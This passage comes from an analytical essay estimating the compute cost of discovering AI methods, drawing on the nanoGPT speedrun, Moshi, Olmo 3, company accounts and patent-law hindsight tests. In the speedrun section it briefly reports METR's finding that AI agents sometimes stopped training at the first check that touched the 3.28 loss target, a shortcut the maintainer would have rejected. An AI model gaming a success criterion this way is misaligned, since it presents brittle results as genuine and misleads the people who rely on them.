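The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids this problem by holding the hardware fixed. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a model as quickly as possible until its loss (the error in predicting the next token) falls to 3.28. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the starting point was Karpathy's recipe for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. In October 2026 Herman Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 (*N-gram hinted language modeling*). At $24 an hour for the machine, a run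 now costs less than five cents, down from $18.

Most of the early gain came from ideas developed outside the contest. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records, which cut the time by a factor of 31. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted gave 3.0, and ideas they invented gave 1.6. Gundlach finds that nearly all the speedup came from doing less arithmetic, and only a factor of 1.1 from doing it more efficiently. But the starting code was already very efficient, so most of the software gains came before the contest.

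In its later study of the contest, METR (2026) estimated that an invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as a copied one. The hours are rough, since an AI model estimated them from the code and METR then corrected them against interviews with two contestants. The factor of eight measures how much effort copying saved the contestants, and would be smaller if it included the work that went into the papers they copied from.

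Even small improvements took many attempts to find. The May 2026 record described in djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) cut the speedrun time by 0.6 seconds with about 15 changed lines of code. Three students tried a couple of dozen branches to find it, most of which made the result worse. In the same month, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that AI agents had made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours, on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. The agents reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, a result anyone can now copy in one run.

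A fixed target also lets a rerun use less compute, because training can stop once the model reaches it. METR found that AI agents working on the speedrun sometimes stopped training at the first check that touched 3.28, which the contest's maintainer would have rejected as brittle. OpenAI in 2019 had no published score to stop at and had to decide for itself when a model was good enough.

### Old methods with new recipes

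Later knowledge can improve old methods as well as new ones. In 2013 researchers at Google released word2vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word so that words with similar uses get similar lists. It seemed to beat older methods, which count how often words occur near each other and then compress the counts. Omer Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Ido Dagan found in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015) that much of the advantage came from settings, such as how to treat very common words and how much weight to give to distant neighbours. When they applied those settings to the counting methods, the old methods improved by similar amounts, and no method was consistently better than the others.

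Counting methods for making word vectors existed in the 1990s, but the settings that later made them competitive with word2vec came largely from word2vec itself. A researcher in 1995 would have had neither those settings nor a strong rival method to compare against, which would have revealed that something was missing.

ResNet-50, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015, was the standard image-recognition network for years. It correctly classified about 75% of the test images in ImageNet, the field's main benchmark. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou trained the same architecture with a 2021 training recipe and got 80.4%, slightly more than the 79.8% that a Vision Transformer of similar size reached in 2020. The recipe included a newer optimiser, images blended in pairs, and 600 passes over the data, several times the usual number in 2015.

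The training recipe mattered just as much for Vision Transformers. When the first ones were trained on ImageNet alone without strong safeguards against overfitting, they scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. With the recipes of 2015, ResNets do better, and with those of 2020 and 2021 the two perform about equally. A historian who compares the 2015 ResNet with the 2020 Vision Transformer will therefore credit the architecture with a gain that mostly came from training. If they use the 2021 ResNet instead, they will think the field had the answer in 2015 and just didn't train it properly.

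xLSTM is a similar case in language modeling. Maximilian Beck, Korbinian Pöppel and colleagues, including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, published it in 2024. They asked how far LSTMs would get with the techniques of modern language models, and reported results competitive with Transformers. But xLSTM differs greatly from the 1997 LSTM. One of its two main components drops the step-by-step dependence that made LSTMs slow to train on parallel chips, and the whole network uses residual connections, which became standard after 2015. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) removes a similar dependence from two older recurrent networks and reports that the modified versions are also competitive with recent designs.

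These results show that an old family of methods had more potential than people thought, but not that anyone was close to achieving it. The people who modernised the LSTM knew what a good language model looks like, how much text it needs and which features of the Transformer to imitate.

Brunborg's record is the most extreme recent example. N-gram models, which predict the next word by looking up what followed the last few words in earlier text, go back to Claude Shannon in 1948. Brunborg built a lookup table from 37 billion tokens and gave its most common continuations to a small neural network as hints. On passages that appear only one to five times in that text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19. Google's 2006 web statistics were already counts of this kind. The missing piece was a network that could learn how much weight to give each hint, and nobody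 could have told from the statistics alone that they would one day make language model training six times faster.

A fair comparison of an old method with a new one requires results for both methods under both the old and the new training recipe. Published comparisons often give only two of these four results. Testing the old method with the new recipe helps in deciding what to build today, but the relevant result for a claim about the past is how the old method performs with the recipe of its own time.

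### An imagined history of the Transformer

A good explanation can hide the search behind a discovery as thoroughly as a good recipe can. In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern proposes a tutorial that would derive the Transformer step by step from the simplest language models. It would start with n-grams, which fail on word combinations absent from their training text. To address this, the next model would give similar words similar lists of numbers. That model uses only a few words at a time, so the next would slide a filter along the text. Information still travels too slowly between distant words, so the tutorial would then let every position mix with every other, using fixed weights. Letting the weights depend on the words themselves leads to attention, and the last step adds markers for word order.

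Each step solves a problem that the previous one exposed, and by the end the Transformer looks obvious. Gwern acknowledges that this sequence is fiction, that the real Transformer came out of a huge amount of trial and error, and that retracing the actual steps would be neither possible nor enlightening. He says the trickiest step is moving from filters that adapt to their input to full attention, and admits that how to do this is not obvious.

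Some of the steps in Gwern's path to the Transformer were published after it. The stage where every position mixes with every other through fixed weights is MLP-Mixer, which Google researchers published in 2021, four years after the Transformer. The path also passes through the Set Transformer, which dates from 2018. So some of the steps that make the invention look easy are simplifications that people found only once they knew what to simplify.

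The tidy version also leaves out the choices that did not work. Suppose the derivation has ten steps, with three plausible fixes at each. If every correct fix lowers the error immediately, as in Gwern's story, the researcher needs at most 30 trials. If no gain appears until all ten are in place, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations to try. Real searches fall somewhere in between. Karpathy's digit network suggests that they are not always close to the 30-trial case, since cross-entropy and ReLU gave no gain when he tried them early or alone.

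Anyone who calls an idea "a small step" from earlier work should be able to name a measurement that would have shown, at the time, that the step was an improvement.

### How patent courts deal with hindsight

Patent judges have long faced a version of this question. US law bars patents on inventions that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field when the inventor applied (for older patents, when the invention was made). By the time a court decides this, the judge or jury has seen the finished device and heard lawyers explain how simple it is.

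Gregory Mandel, a law professor, measured hindsight bias in mock jurors in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006). All of them read about a problem and the technology available to solve it. In a scenario based on a real patent for a practice baseball, 24% of those who had not seen the invention thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with 76% of those who had. In a third group, which saw the invention and received jury instructions that warned against hindsight, 66% still called it obvious.

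The gap of 52 percentage points is about five times the average in Fischhoff's first experiment. Some of it may arise because people who have not seen the invention can only judge whether some solution would have been obvious, while people who have seen it judge a particular solution. Still, a historian of AI also judges a solution they have already seen, and the weak effect of the warning agrees with laboratory findings on telling people about the bias.

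Courts do more than warn against hindsight. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court told judges to establish what people in the field already knew, how the invention differed from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. It also allowed them to consider outside evidence, such as whether others had tried and failed, and whether the field had a long-standing unmet need. Both kinds of evidence concern events before the invention, which hindsight cannot easily distort. If many competent people wanted a solution, had the means to find it and did not, it was probably not obvious.

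The phrase "obvious to try" covers a harder case, in which a researcher could have reached the invention by working through the options. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court said that this can make an invention obvious when there is a known need and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions. An appeals court had described the limits in *In re O'Farrell* (1988). Being able to vary every parameter until something worked is not enough if earlier research gave no indication of which parameters mattered. A promising general approach is also not enough if earlier research gave only general guidance on how to carry it out.

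Examiners at the European Patent Office ask whether a skilled person would have arrived at the invention, not merely whether they could have.

Much of this applies to AI. One can imagine a researcher who knows everything published by a given date and nothing later, and ask what that person would have tried next. The *O'Farrell* limits fit neural networks especially well, because training one means choosing many parameters at once with little theory about which ones matter. By that standard, "use attention" might have been a promising general approach in some earlier year without the Transformer being obvious to try.

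Other parts of the legal test don't fit AI history well. The imaginary practitioner has read every relevant publication, which no real lab has done. The practitioner also has only ordinary skill, while claims about AI history are usually about what the best lab could have done. Courts also have to reach a yes-or-no verdict, so a case that was 60% a matter of ideas gets the same result as one that was entirely a matter of ideas.

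The biggest difference is that an obvious invention can still be out of reach. Patent courts mostly consider whether people would have thought of an invention, so an idea that everyone had but nobody could afford to test would count as obvious. In AI, that describes a typical compute-limited advance. An advance that was affordable but not obvious is closer to idea-limited, so evidence of non-obviousness, which courts use to uphold a patent, tends to support the claim that an AI breakthrough could have come earlier.

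Failed attempts and long-felt need are weaker evidence of a missing idea in AI than in patent law. US patent examiners already consider whether a need went unmet because nobody was interested in the product, rather than because nobody knew how to make it. In AI, one also has to consider what computers the people who failed were using. Ten years of failed attempts at a language model suggest a missing idea only if the computers of those years could have trained one that worked.

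## Estimate the search cost from project records

The third step is to use the computing needed for a final training run to estimate the computing needed for the search that led to it. Nobody can measure how much a 2005 lab would have needed to find the recipe for GPT-2, but some recent teams recorded nearly everything they ran on the way to a finished model, so we can compare their search with their final run.

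The development ratio is all the compute spent developing a model, including the final training run, divided by the compute of the final run. The imaginary translation team used 12 × 10^18 FLOP on its search and 10^18 on the final run, so its ratio was 13. A ratio of 1 would mean that the team's first run worked and it tried nothing else.

### How to compute the ratio

The best source is a log of every job, which gives the GPU-hours for each one (the number of GPUs times the hours they ran). The estimate is the total GPU-hours of all jobs divided by the GPU-hours of the final run. A rougher estimate, from company accounts, is a year's spending on research computing divided by the estimated cost of the final runs behind that year's models.

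Papers often give only a percentage, and the ratio of the total to the final run depends on what that percentage is measured against. If development took 50% of the total, the ratio is 2. If it took 50% as much as the final run, the ratio is 1.5.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na et al., 2025) uses a formula in which the cost of a result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing one training example, D is the number of examples and H is the number of experiments. Developers mostly report the run cost, E × D, and leave out H.

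H would equal the development ratio if every experiment were as large as the final run, but most are smaller. If a team does N other runs that average a fraction s of the final run's size, the ratio is 1 + N × s. The translation team did 84 other runs that averaged a seventh of the final run's size, so its ratio was 1 + 84/7 = 13. A high ratio can come from many experiments or from large ones.

### Two early estimates

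Arguably the first full record of this kind is for LISA, a 2018 model that analyses the grammar of a sentence and works out who did what to whom. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, went through the logs of the 172-day project. The team had run 4,789 jobs, which took 9,998 GPU-days, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running continuously for six months. Training one model took 120 GPU-hours, so the whole project used about 2,000 times as much GPU time as a single training run.

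That number comes from a time when the final run took little compute. LISA trained in five days on a single GPU, so the team could run something close to the full model thousands of times. The average job lasted about 50 hours, or 42% of the final run. Nobody could run that many near-full-size jobs for a model whose final run occupies a data centre for months.

For larger models, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, needed a ratio to estimate what GPT-3, GPT-4 and two others had cost to develop. They had little to go on, so they assumed a range of 1.2 to 4 with a median of 2.2. Their evidence was as follows:

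- The smaller versions of GPT-3 add 14% to the compute of the largest one, so its ratio was at least 1.14. Cottier and colleagues think the true figure was almost certainly higher, because this leaves out failures and other experiments.
- About 63% of the compute for BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, went to smaller models, which gives 2.7.
- The developers of OPT-175B put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
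- Across Meta's AI infrastructure, experiments used about half as much as training, which gives 1.5. But "training" there includes some tuning and retraining.

OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, so its developers already knew that a model of that size and design would work. A ratio of about 2 may be reasonable for a replication, but it is weak evidence of what the original took.

### Moshi

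The most detailed record so far is for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations in real time. Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, built it from scratch over nine months. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu et al., 2026) analyses the lab's logs of 3,534 training runs. The logs leave out the language model that served as Moshi's backbone, but Kyutai supplied totals for that. Altogether the project used about 3 million GPU-hours.

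The final versions of all the components took less than 4% of this total. The figures for individual components imply about 3.8%, which makes the total about 26 times what the final versions took. Designing and tuning the architecture, including directions that Kyutai later dropped, took 71%. Ablations and safety analyses took 11%, mostly after the final model was finished. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, where "failed" means the result was too poor to use even for choosing settings.

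Kyutai had 1,472 failed runs, 42% of the total, but cancelled most of them quickly. Just 13% of all runs used 89% of the compute. Someone who counts experiments in old lab notebooks without knowing how long each one ran could therefore badly misestimate the compute used.

The ratio varied greatly between components:

| Component of Moshi | How new it was | Final run as share of the component's compute | Development ratio |
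|---|---|---|---|
| Language model backbone | Standard design | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Data generator, which makes training speech | Variant of the main model, built after it | 8.2% to 10.6%, depending on the stage | 9 to 12 |
| Main speech model | New | About 2.5% | About 40 |
| Tokeniser, which turns sound into tokens | Standard kind | 0.9% | About 110 |

López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the gap between the backbone and the main model to novelty. Developers of text models have scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a large model will perform from tests on small ones, so they can do much of their search on small models. Speech models had no equivalent, so Kyutai had to do more of its testing at large scale. The tokeniser is an exception to this pattern, because its final run was so small that even modest experiments gave it a high ratio.

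LISA and Moshi took a similar number of runs, but Moshi's ratio without the backbone was only about 50 because its runs were smaller. The average Moshi run was about 1.5% of the size of the final runs, compared with 42% for LISA.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes its Olmo language models along with their data and code. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the compute for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Development took 82.2% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, so total compute was 5.6 times the non-development compute.

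They also split the total by stage. Pretraining teaches the model to predict trillions of tokens of text, and mid-training continues this on a smaller, selected set. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, and preference optimisation uses pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and a program rewards the correct ones.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share | Ratio |
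|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% | 12 |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

The experiments for mid-training alone used 2.4 million GPU-hours, more than all the final runs together.

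The same group's 2025 study covered earlier Olmo models, for which nearly all the work was pretraining. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the final runs used 913, so the total was 1.5 times what the final runs used. In GPU-hours, the ratio is 1.7. The 2026 paper reports that development of the earlier models took about 50% of total compute, but the 2025 study's figure was 50% of what training took, or about a third of the total. The increase in development's share between the two generations was therefore larger than the 2026 paper states.

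Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, since each needs its own search. That can't be the whole reason, because the ratio for pretraining alone also rose to 3.2. Part of the difference may come from how runs were classified. The 2025 study counts six unreleased models, trained for internal experiments, as final runs. Treating them as development instead raises the electricity ratio from 1.5 to about 1.7.

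### Company accounts

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) examined the finances of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs for the companies' released models from the FLOP each run needed, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the rental price. They allowed a quarter's delay between spending and release.

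Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024, they accounted for 9.6%. Total research compute spending was therefore 4.4 times the spending on final runs at MiniMax, 8.1 times at Z.ai and 10.4 times at OpenAI.

The OpenAI figure depends on several guesses. Epoch AI took the spending from documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which made the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The ratio would be about 8 if the cost were spread over one year and about 12.5 if it were spread over three.

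The cost of the largest final run, GPT-4.5, is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying all the low values gives $130 million and all the high values $1.2 billion, though the true cost is unlikely to be near either end.

OpenAI has grown a lot since 2024, so its split of compute between research and final runs may have changed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

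### All the ratios together

| Project or company | Unit | Development ratio | What affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, 2018 | GPU-hours | About 2,000 | Very small final run |
| GPT-3-era models | Compute | 1.2 to 4 (assumed) | Evidence comes partly from replications |
| Olmo models up to 2025 | Electricity, GPU-hours | 1.5 to 1.7 | Mostly pretraining |
| Moshi, whole project | GPU-hours | About 26 | Includes ablations done afterwards |
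| Moshi, backbone | GPU-hours | 6.5 | Standard design |
| Moshi, main model | GPU-hours | About 40 | New design |
| Olmo 3, whole project | GPU-hours | 5.6 | Leaves out synthetic data |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | GPU-hours | 3.2 | Standard design |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Dollars | 10.4 | Covers the whole company |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Dollars | 8.1 | Covers the whole company |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Dollars | 4.4 | Covers the whole company, including video |

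These numbers are not directly comparable, because dollars and GPU-hours include time when the chips do little, while FLOP do not. Experiments probably waste more time than final runs because of crashes, debugging and gaps between jobs. If OpenAI's experiments did half as many FLOP per dollar as its final runs, its ratio of 10.4 in dollars would be 5.7 in FLOP. GPU-hours are the more useful unit for a claim about an old machine, because researchers in 2005 would have had crashes and gaps too.

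The Olmo team used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to produce synthetic data, which is training text that other models write. Morrison and colleagues count these hours separately because the chips were a different type, but they estimate carbon emissions for everything. By that measure, the ratio is 5.3 without the synthetic data and 6.3 with it.

Company accounts also include research for models that come out years later or never. In a fast-growing company this makes the ratio too high, since some of this year's research spending is for next year's much larger final runs. Morrison and colleagues see the company figures as support for their own 82.2%. Both show that final runs take a minority of the compute, but the closeness of the numbers means little because the 82.2% covers a single family of models, while the company figures cover everything a company tried in a year.

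### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many people have read this figure as the cost of the whole project, although DeepSeek noted that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

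The excluded work was substantial. DeepSeek had already tested the model's two main architectural features in its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2. The last stage of training used only 5,000 GPU-hours, but it drew on the output of another DeepSeek model, R1, whose training the reported cost does not include. DeepSeek also said that it never had to return to an earlier point in the run, which is easier when a team has already found its mistakes in earlier work.

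The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) gives DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure without mentioning that it excludes experiments, and compares it with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million in hardware and energy, while the hardware for its whole development cost about $90 million. The GPT-4 range may therefore include the kind of experiments that the DeepSeek figure leaves out.

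*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) is more careful, because it compares two final runs, 2.8 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.8 million, on better chips, for a Llama model of similar quality. That is good evidence that better training recipes reduce the compute a run needs. But the paper also argues that DeepSeek-V3's training time alone suggests algorithms would keep improving if advances in compute stopped. Training time can't show this, because it doesn't measure how much compute DeepSeek needed to find the improvements.

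Nobody outside DeepSeek can say what the total was. Olmo 3's ratio would put it at about $31 million, and Z.ai's at about $45 million. Either would still be much less than OpenAI spent, so DeepSeek's result remains an achievement even when the excluded costs are counted.

### Do followers search less?

A company at the frontier has to test many directions to find one that works. A company behind it can read papers, hear rumours, train on a leading model's answers, or know that something is possible. Followers would therefore be expected to use a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu checked whether the two Chinese companies did.

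MiniMax fits the pattern, with a share of 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. According to Anthropic, MiniMax also collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train on. Z.ai, at 12.3%, is close to OpenAI. The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies can't settle the question. More data may follow as other developers go public, such as Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October.

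The search share is a weak test anyway. A follower that halves its search and also trains a model half the size saves a great deal, but its share stays the same. Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax spent $141 million, against $5 billion at OpenAI. Their models were also smaller and less capable, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from copying.

Comparisons within one project are more informative. For each GPU-hour of final training, Kyutai spent about 39 GPU-hours on search for its new speech model and 5.5 for its standard backbone, a sevenfold difference. The data generator, which reused the main model's design, also needed much less search than the main model. Strubell and colleagues estimated that adapting the finished LISA model to a new data set takes 24 jobs, compared with 4,789 to develop it. METR's factor of eight between invented and copied changes in the nanoGPT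 speedrun is consistent with these comparisons.

Following a well-known design probably saves most of the search, but not all of it. Even with such a design, Kyutai used 6.5 times the compute of its final backbone run, and the Olmo team used 3.2 times that of its final pretraining. A 2005 lab given a good description of GPT-2, but not the exact recipe, should expect multiples at least that large.

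### Which way the ratios err

These ratios are probably too low for a first discovery. The records begin when a project begins, and by then other people have done much of the search. Moshi's main model is a Transformer, but its ratio of 40 leaves out the work that led to the Transformer, as well as the work behind the optimisers, initialisations and training software that Kyutai adopted from others.

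An established lab's records for a project can also understate its search cost when the exploratory work sits in the logs of an earlier model. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest that Kyutai's recorded search cost is so high partly because the lab was new and had no earlier projects to draw on. Other records are incomplete. BLOOM's published total, for example, covers only the computer on which its team did the final run.

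All of these projects also succeeded. A team that spends its whole budget without finding a working recipe has no final run to divide by, so it never appears in such a table. Whether to add other teams' failures to the cost is a separate decision. A ratio of compute also leaves out people's time. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models they studied.

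Other things push the ratio too high. Some of the compute goes to checking or polishing the result, such as the 11% that Kyutai spent on ablations and safety analyses. Without that 11%, Moshi's ratio falls from about 26 to about 23. The later stages of Olmo 3 turn a text predictor into an assistant. GPT-2 was never an assistant, so Olmo 3's pretraining ratio of 3.2 is a better guide for GPT-2 than its total ratio of 5.6. The ratio is also inflated when the final run uses very little compute, as LISA's did.

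The most important reason is that a ratio reflects the compute a team chose to use, which may be much more than it needed. Strubell and colleagues describe 123 grid searches, in which the LISA team systematically tried combinations of settings. Teams with 60 free GPUs do that, while a team with one slow machine would think harder and try fewer things. It would also miss some improvements that only a broad search finds, so we can't assume it would have reached the same recipe with less compute.

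A range of ratios therefore seems better than a single one. If the GPT-2 run took 138 days on BlueGene/L, the whole project would have occupied the machine for a year and two months at Olmo 3's pretraining ratio of 3.2, almost ten years at Moshi's overall ratio of 26, and about fifteen years at the main model's ratio of 40.

A large language model would have been at least as new in 2005 as Moshi was in 2024, so the higher ratios are more relevant. At a ratio of 40, the project would have taken four and a half years even at BlueGene/L's full benchmark speed, and the machine was in service for four. At a more realistic 30% of that speed, the project would have fit into those four years only if the ratio were below about 11. Kyutai's ratio was roughly 11 for the data generator, which was a variant of a model it had just built.

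## Decide which failed branches to count

Project records leave out other teams' spending on failed attempts and the cost of the earlier research a project built on. The fourth step is to decide how much of that spending to count as part of the search.

### Where to draw the boundary

The imaginary translation team used 13 × 10^18 FLOP, including 10^18 for its final run. Suppose its winning design relied on a component that another group had used 20 × 10^18 FLOP to develop, and that five other labs each used 15 × 10^18 FLOP on rival designs that never worked.

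| Boundary | Total FLOP | Multiple of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| The project | 13 × 10^18 | 13 |
| The project and the earlier work it builds on | 33 × 10^18 | 33 |
| All groups working on the problem | 108 × 10^18 | 108 |

Which failed branches to count depends on the claim. The project total is enough if the component already existed at the claimed date, which the dated list of borrowed knowledge from the second step shows. If the component came later, the resources used to develop it count as part of the search. The total for all groups fits a claim about the whole field, such as "somebody would have found it by 2010", because somebody had to try the rival designs before anyone could know that they failed.

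A wider boundary also includes more machines. The slow machine in the earlier example would take 34 years to perform 108 × 10^18 FLOP, but seven groups would have had seven machines. The component would have taken 6.3 years and the translation project another 4.1, while the five rival labs worked in parallel, so the field would have needed about ten and a half years. That assumes seven interested labs at the earlier date, and a young field may have only one or two.

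### Which failures count

A failed branch counts if a competent team at the earlier date could not have ranked it below the winner. In 2016, for example, a team that wanted to replace recurrent networks in translation could have chosen attention or convolution, which slides small filters along the text. Facebook researchers published a strong convolutional system in May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper. Both were sensible choices, so experiments with convolution count towards the effort of finding the Transformer. Runs that repeated a published negative result don't count, because the team could have known better. Runs that failed because of ordinary bugs do count, since competent teams have bugs too.

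A single lab would not have tried every rival design. If it couldn't rank the six designs in the example, it would have tried them in an arbitrary order, and on average half of the five losers would have come before the winner. That adds 2.5 × 15 × 10^18 FLOP to the project's own 13 × 10^18, for a total of about 50 times the final run. If informed people at the time favored some designs, the one-half weight should change. A losing design that nearly every expert would have tried first counts almost in full.

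The evidence for such a ranking has to come from before the discovery, such as grant decisions, reviews, and what rival labs chose to work on. Otherwise hindsight biases the judgment of what a competent team would have preferred, because anyone who knows which branch succeeded will find reasons to favor it.

### Shared costs and double counting

Many projects can use the result of one search. In 2019 Google researchers used an automated search to find the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient variant of the Transformer. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), reports that using it for a single chatbot, Meena, saved about 15 times the energy that the search had used. The paper compares the search to designing an efficient light bulb on a supercomputer, where nobody would add the energy used to design it to the total for every bulb.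 *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), reports that the search used 7.5 megawatt-hours, and that a 2021 search that found an even faster design, Primer, used 6.2.

For a claim about a first discovery, the search counts in full, but only once, because the first lab has to pay for all of it before anyone can reuse the result. Spreading the cost over all later users makes sense when working out what each model cost. General software and computers that a lab already had for other purposes add nothing to the cost of the search. If they did not exist yet at the earlier date, someone would have had to build them.

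A failed run can save later work. If it shows that a whole family of designs can't work, that run counts, but the runs it made unnecessary do not. Publishing the failure lets other labs avoid repeating it; otherwise, several labs may run the same failed experiment.

The easiest way to double count is to combine two methods of estimating the search. A development ratio, such as Olmo 3's, already includes the project's failed runs, so multiplying a run's cost by that ratio and then adding the failed runs counts them twice.

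### The arithmetic of repeated trials

If each trial costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a team needs 1/p trials on average to succeed, so the expected cost is c/p. The chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each trial takes 10^18 FLOP and one in 200 succeeds, a team needs 2 × 10^20 FLOP on average to get a success, but a team with exactly that much compute has only a 63% chance of getting one. The last column below gives the time on BlueGene/L at 30% of its benchmark speed.

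| Chance of success | Trials needed | FLOP | Days on BlueGene/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 139 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 19 |
| 63% | 200 | 2 × 10^20 | 28 |
| 90% | 460 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 63 |
| 99% | 919 | 9.2 × 10^20 | 127 |

A team that has failed 200 times can't tell whether it has been unlucky or its approach is hopeless. More than a third of teams with a good approach would fail that many times, and many of them would stop.

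The value of p depends largely on how the choices in a recipe interact, as in the imagined derivation of the Transformer. With six choices of five options each, a team needs about 30 runs if each choice can be tested separately. If only one combination works, the team will try about half of the 5^6 = 15,625 combinations on average before finding it. At 10^18 FLOP per run, BlueGene/L would take four days in the first case and almost three years in the second. If the choices form three pairs and interact only within each pair, the team needs 25 runs per pair, or 75 in total.

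The formulas assume that trials are independent, but real trials often aren't. In the 15,625 example, each failure rules out one combination, so the next trial is more likely to succeed. The team therefore needs about half of 1/p trials on average.

Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect and are more dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the available data is too small for any design to work, and that otherwise each trial has a 1 in 100 chance of success. The average chance per trial is still 1 in 200. But after 460 trials the chance of at least one success is just under 50%, whereas the formula gives 90%, and more trials can't raise it above 50%. A researcher in 2005 whose language models failed for lack of data would have been in this position without knowing it.

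The cost c also changes over time. If machines double in speed every two years, a lab facing a 15-year search would finish in under eight years by waiting five years and then buying a new computer. So no sensible lab would start a very long search.

### What published innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether limits on computing power would slow the discovery of better methods. It lists 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used or adapted. Barnett chose them because they went into real models, whether or not other researchers cited them often.

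For each one, he read the original paper, estimated the FLOP needed to train every model in it, and added up the estimates. For the Transformer, this included the ablations. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 used negligible compute, mostly because they are faster ways to do exactly the same calculation. Developers can check such a method in a few steps, although some of these checks used thousands of chips.

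| Innovation | Date of paper | FLOP in reported experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding for translation | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 |

Among the innovations that used more than negligible compute, compute use grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more on each innovation.

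Barnett then found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100 GPUs. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow progress in algorithms.

Half of the 36 entries in Barnett's table fit under a cap of 10^21 FLOP, the round figure for GPT-2, but that half is unusual. Nine of those 18 entries used negligible compute. Of the other 27 entries in the table, only a third pass, and none of the eight from 2024 do. The table also lists two methods twice, because DeepSeek tested or adapted them after someone else had introduced them. That is reasonable for a list of experiments, but it would be double counting in a list of ideas.

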